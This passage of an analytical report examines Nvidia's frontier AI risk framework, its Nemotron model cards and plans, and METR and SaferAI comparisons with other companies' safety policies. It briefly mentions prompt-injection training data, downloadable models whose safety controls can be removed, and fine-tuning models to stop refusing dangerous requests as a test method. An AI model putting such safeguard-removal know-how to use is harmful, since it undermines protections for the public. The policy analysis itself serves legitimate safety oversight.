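If Nvidia followed its own procedure, Ultra's model card should contain the results of a risk assessment. Nvidia recommends the model for agents, chatbots and "other AI-powered applications", which is close to the document's idea of undefined capabilities. That suggests a score of MR5, or MR4 if Nvidia considers the capabilities distinct, and both scores require a completed DRA.

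Nvidia gives no MR score or residual risk in the card's description, benchmark results or ethics section. The card's references include the Nemotron 3 collection and the technical report, but not the *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*. The benchmarks measure skills such as programming, science, web browsing and work with long documents. None is designed to test for the four frontier hazards that Simkin and colleagues name. The card links to separate "subcards" on safety, explainability, bias and privacy, where Nvidia may have recorded more.

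One sentence in the card does resemble the Risk Assessment. It advises customers who build Ultra into their own systems to use "the V-model methodology", which pairs each stage of design with a matching test, and which Simkin and colleagues also use to organise product development. The sentence does not record tests that Nvidia ran.

Nvidia did train Ultra to be safer. Its reinforcement learning included safety exercises, and the card lists one training set of 44,091 synthetic safety examples and another of 132,067 multilingual ones. Other sets deal with malicious code and with instructions that attackers hide in material an agent reads. Nvidia also offers a separate filter, Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, which checks text and images for 24 categories of content.

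These controls don't show how much Ultra could help someone who removed them, which is a practical concern because anyone can download the model. The training data listed in the card also includes several chemistry datasets, some built from the molecule databases ChEMBL and ZINC. This is normal for a model meant to be good at science, but it makes it more important to publish a test of whether the model helps with chemical weapons.

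Scale AI's test of a Nemotron model on dangerous prompts comes closest to such a test, but it mainly measures whether the model refuses, and a model can refuse to help with a task it could do very well.

### Nemotron 4

The definition of a frontier model will matter more if Nvidia's models catch up with the best. BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia building 1-trillion-parameter Nemotron 4 to rival open AI models* (August 2026), a Reuters story based on reporting by The Information, described plans for a Nemotron 4 model with at least 1 trillion parameters. Nvidia did not confirm the details, but Kari Briski, its vice president of generative AI, said every company and country needs "accessible frontier open models".

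On 1 December, NVIDIA announced that Nemotron 4 Super, the first model in the family, would come out in early 2027 with "frontier accuracy for agentic tasks".

The largest Nemotron 4 model could have legal consequences in Europe before it does in California. If it has 1 trillion parameters and activates a tenth of them, as Ultra does, 100 billion would be active. Pretraining would then pass the EU threshold after about 17 trillion tokens, fewer than Nvidia used for Ultra, and the California threshold after about 170 trillion.

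According to Nvidia's overview, the Nemotron 4 family will be built on a base model that Nvidia is developing with the French company Mistral AI. Mistral signed the Seoul commitments but was not among the twelve companies that METR listed in December 2025 as having published a safety policy. Nvidia's document has no rule for deciding who assesses a jointly built model.

Nvidia may now use "frontier" to mean the best open models. If Nemotron 4 led those but trailed the best closed ones, it would fall outside both the Seoul commitments' definition and Nvidia's own. If it matched the closed models, only the Seoul definition would cover it. Nvidia has promised to review its framework regularly, but the current copy is still dated August 2025 and still includes the statement that no frontier models are under development.

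## How did METR, SaferAI and others compare it with other companies' frameworks?

METR and SaferAI have each compared Nvidia's document with the eleven other published frameworks. METR checked which common elements each framework contains, and SaferAI graded them in detail. Both put Nvidia in the lower half and found that its document lacks capability thresholds.

### METR's comparison

METR includes Nvidia's document in its index of twelve published company policies. It lists IBM and Samsung separately, because IBM only summarised its existing practices and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on devices. Nvidia's place in the main list suggests that METR accepts the document as a framework for severe risks, but METR warns that indexing the policies "should not be considered an endorsement of their substance".

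The two 2025 editions of *Common Elements* go further. This is what METR found in Nvidia's text, and how many of the twelve policies had each element by December:

| Element | Nvidia, March | Nvidia, December | All policies, December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | No | No | 9 |
| Security for model weights | Yes | Yes | 11 |
| Deployment safeguards | Yes | Yes | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | No | No | 9 |
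| Conditions for halting development | No | Yes | 8 |
| Drawing out full capabilities in tests | No | No | 7 |
| Timing and frequency of tests | No | No | 9 |
| Accountability | No | Yes | 12 |
| Plan for updating the policy | Yes | Yes | 12 |

In March, Nvidia and Cohere had the fewest elements, with three each. By December, Nvidia had five, the same as Naver and one more than Cohere. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42 had all nine.

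METR calls its report descriptive, and its table shows only whether a topic appears in each company's framework. Nvidia and G42 both get a "yes" for securing model weights. METR quotes one sentence from Nvidia, in which the company promises "rigorous security protocols" without describing them, while G42 sets out four levels of security, each matched to a level of capability.

The missing elements are therefore more informative. "Drawing out full capabilities" means testing a model as a determined attacker would use it, for example after fine-tuning (further training) it to stop refusing dangerous requests. In the passage METR quotes, OpenAI says fine-tuning is suitable "if the weights will be released". Nvidia regularly releases weights, so this element matters more for it than for companies that keep their models on their own servers.

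Naver aims to test its systems every quarter, and Microsoft repeats its first-stage assessment at least every six months. Simkin and colleagues write only that stress tests of frontier models should run at "a relatively high frequency" during development.

Nvidia could say that a company without frontier models doesn't need thresholds yet. But METR describes two policies that deal with this situation:

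- **Magic** set a tripwire. If one of its models scores above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, Magic must add a full set of dangerous-capability tests and planned safeguards to its policy before it develops the model much further or releases it.
- **G42** starts with cheap tests. It presumes that a model is below a danger threshold if it does worse on relevant benchmarks than another company's model that is known to be clearly below it. Otherwise, G42 tests the model in more depth.

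Either approach would cost Nvidia little while its models trail the best, and would tell outsiders when that had changed.

METR also compares the dangers each policy covers. It notes that Nvidia and Cohere emphasise risks in particular domains instead of focusing only on catastrophes. Nvidia's policy covers manipulation and discrimination, which few others do. But eight of the twelve policies cover automated AI research, loss of human control or both, and Nvidia's covers neither.

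### SaferAI's scores

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI graded the same twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria adapt risk management practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and are grouped into four equally weighted dimensions. Each framework was scored on each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard), and commitments worded with "may" scored lower than those worded with "will". One researcher first scored three of the dimensions and another scored the fourth, governance. Two more then checked the scores for consistency.

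| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Analysis and evaluation | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 11% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 24% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 22% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
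| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| **Nvidia** | **16%** | **23%** | **14%** | **11%** | **14%** |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 17% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% |

Nvidia tied with xAI for eighth place, close to the median. xAI did better at identifying and analysing risks, while Nvidia did better at treating and governing them. Governance is the only dimension in which Nvidia beat the median.

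All the scores are low. A framework that combined the best answer from any company on every criterion would still get only 51%.

### What earned Nvidia credit

Nvidia received the highest mark of any company for risk culture, 75%. It also scored 75% for tracking risks, the same as OpenAI, because it has a repository of hazards matched to its products. It scored 75% for its incident-handling procedures, which include safety drills, ahead of Anthropic and G42 on 50%. Its 50% for a central risk function was the highest in the study.

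Some of these marks look generous. The risk culture mark is based on a few sentences in the governance chapter that mention training, "open dialogue" and interviews with engineers. Stelling and colleagues also treat Nvidia's ambiguous passage on safety drills as a commitment.

The mark for a central risk function, which is based on Nvidia's reference to "separate teams tasked with risk management", is harder to defend. Simkin and colleagues do not mention a central body that coordinates these teams, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that Nvidia does not specify the teams' exact roles.

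### Where Nvidia lost marks

Nvidia's weakest dimension was analysis and evaluation, at 11%. It scored 10% for describing a risk tolerance in words and 0% for quantifying one, and received the same scores for capability thresholds. Stelling and colleagues note that Nvidia names benchmarks without specifying which results would require action.

They make a similar criticism of the disinformation template, in which controls cut a risk score from 49 to 5. Nvidia does not explain how it reached those numbers, how confident it is in them or why 5 would be acceptable.

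Stelling and colleagues suggest that Nvidia could easily set a tolerance by choosing a number that residual scores must stay below. This would work badly with the present formula. A limit of 10 would block the hypothetical photo app that slightly alters colours (32) but allow the model with a small chance of helping to build a biological weapon (7.5). They prefer a tolerance stated as the probability of a given number of deaths or amount of economic damage, which would avoid this problem.

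In governance, Nvidia scored 0% for internal audits, external audits, a board risk committee and any other oversight body. Audit and oversight make up 40% of the governance score, so Nvidia could have scored at most 60%. It also scored zero for having outside experts check its risk models, safeguards or test results.

Nvidia scored 25% for its coverage of known risks. It lost marks for omitting loss of control and automated AI research, and received 10% for justifying what it left out. Simkin and colleagues write that they confirmed their list of hazards against existing literature, but do not discuss either omission.

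The study's summary of Nvidia seems to contradict itself, listing a "robust risk modeling methodology" among the strengths and "lacking risk modeling" among the weaknesses. Stelling and colleagues use "risk modelling" to mean tracing the steps by which a model could lead to a particular harm, as xAI does in five steps for biological and chemical weapons. Nvidia does not do this and scored 0% for defining such a method. The praise refers to Nvidia's formula for scoring hazards, which earned 50% for prioritising severe and probable risks.

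Even that 50% is doubtful. Stelling and colleagues praise Nvidia for breaking severity into parts, but neither part measures how much harm a hazard does.

### How much weight the scores can bear

The study measures what companies have written down. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that this underrates a company with good internal practices and a thin document, and overrates one that breaks detailed promises. They also check whether a process is present but cannot judge its quality, so a company could get full marks for a threshold that is set far too high.

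The standard is deliberately aspirational, and Nvidia's score of 16% does not mean that it manages 16% of its risks or is half as safe as Anthropic. SaferAI also helped to write G42's framework, which came third. The paper discloses this, but it is a reason for caution about G42's lead over Nvidia, especially as SaferAI and G42 may share a view of what a framework should contain.

There are smaller problems in Nvidia's own results:

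- Stelling and colleagues credit Nvidia with "extreme isolation of weight storage" and "advanced insider threat programs". Neither phrase is in the copy that Nvidia now hosts. They may come from an earlier version or be a mistake.
- Nvidia's three marks for capability thresholds and related indicators are 10%, 0% and 10%. With the stated weights, they average 5.5%, but the study gives a subtotal of 15%.
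- The study awards "partial credit" for the frequency of Nvidia's tests, but the recorded score is 0%.

Correcting the subtotal would lower Nvidia's overall score to about 15%. Halving its 50% score for describing its security measures would lower the overall score by less than one more percentage point. Nvidia would still be well ahead of Magic, but a gap of one or two points between companies means very little.

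Other trackers can rank the companies differently because they assess different evidence. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch gives DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, and the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index also rates DeepMind higher. AI Lab Watch and the Index also cover evidence outside the frameworks, such as safety research and the documents published with models.

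The scores also go out of date quickly. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy that had scored 34%, and the new one no longer includes a promise to pause unilaterally.

METR and SaferAI used different methods, but both found that Nvidia's framework has no usable capability thresholds, no serious plan for drawing out a model's full abilities and no schedule for testing. These shared findings are more reliable than Nvidia's exact rank. The two disagree on pausing development. METR credits Nvidia with conditions for a halt, but SaferAI gives it only 25% because the framework doesn't specify what would trigger one.

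### Nvidia's case for flexibility

Nvidia's best defence is Simkin and colleagues' objection to uniform rules, which implies that these comparisons use the wrong standard. Most of the other frameworks apply only to the most capable general-purpose models, so they can be more specific. Nvidia's also has to apply to products such as shop cameras, so it naturally covers biological weapons in less detail.

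This is a good argument against requiring the same controls for every product, but a much weaker reason to have no thresholds for frontier models, which Nvidia already treats as a separate group with their own hazards and restrictions. Microsoft and Amazon also sell a wide variety of AI products, and both have published thresholds that apply only to their frontier models. In the passage METR quotes, Microsoft even defends its thresholds as flexible, explaining that it describes them in words to suit "different models and contexts".

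Nvidia knew what reviewers would look for. In their footnotes, Simkin and colleagues twice cite an earlier SaferAI method, from 2024, for rating developers' risk management, and they also cite METR's first *Common Elements* report. They cite the paper *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* in their sentence on "maximum permissible harm" but never state such a maximum.

### The document against the Seoul commitments

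The Seoul commitments are a fairer test than SaferAI's criteria, because Nvidia agreed to them. This table applies each paragraph to the text of the document, leaving aside what Nvidia may do in private:

| Seoul commitment | What Nvidia's document contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| I. Assess risks across the life cycle | Assessment from the design stage, repeated after major changes, and testing before release | Met |
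| II. Set thresholds for intolerable risk | Risk categories that decide who approves a product, but no level of risk that Nvidia would refuse to accept | Absent |
| III. Explain mitigations, including security for weights | Many possible controls and a promise to restrict access to weights, with few details on security | Partly met |
| IV. Set out steps for when a model reaches a threshold, including stopping | A mention of pausing "when necessary", with no trigger or procedure | Absent |
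| V. Keep investing in these abilities | Testing tools under active development and a promise to update the framework, but no plan to develop thresholds | Partly met |
| VI. Assign roles and resources | Risk teams with authority to intervene, but no named roles or resources | Partly met |
| VII. Be open about implementation | A public method and a promise to put results in model cards, but no account of how Nvidia has applied the method to a frontier model or prepared to do so | Partly met |
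| VIII. Explain how outsiders take part | Volunteers contribute to the garak scanner, but there is no explanation of any outside role in assessing models, the framework or Nvidia's adherence to it | Absent |

Some of these judgements are debatable. A more lenient reader could call Paragraph IV partly met, since METR gave Nvidia credit for halting development. Paragraph VIII asks companies to explain how outsiders are involved "if at all", so Nvidia could have met it by stating that no outsiders are involved.

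Nvidia's framework most clearly fails Paragraph II of the commitments, because it sets no threshold. Having no frontier model is a good reason not to publish test results, but a threshold is meant to be set before a model reaches it. Magic joined the commitments on the same day as Nvidia, and its policy includes a threshold.
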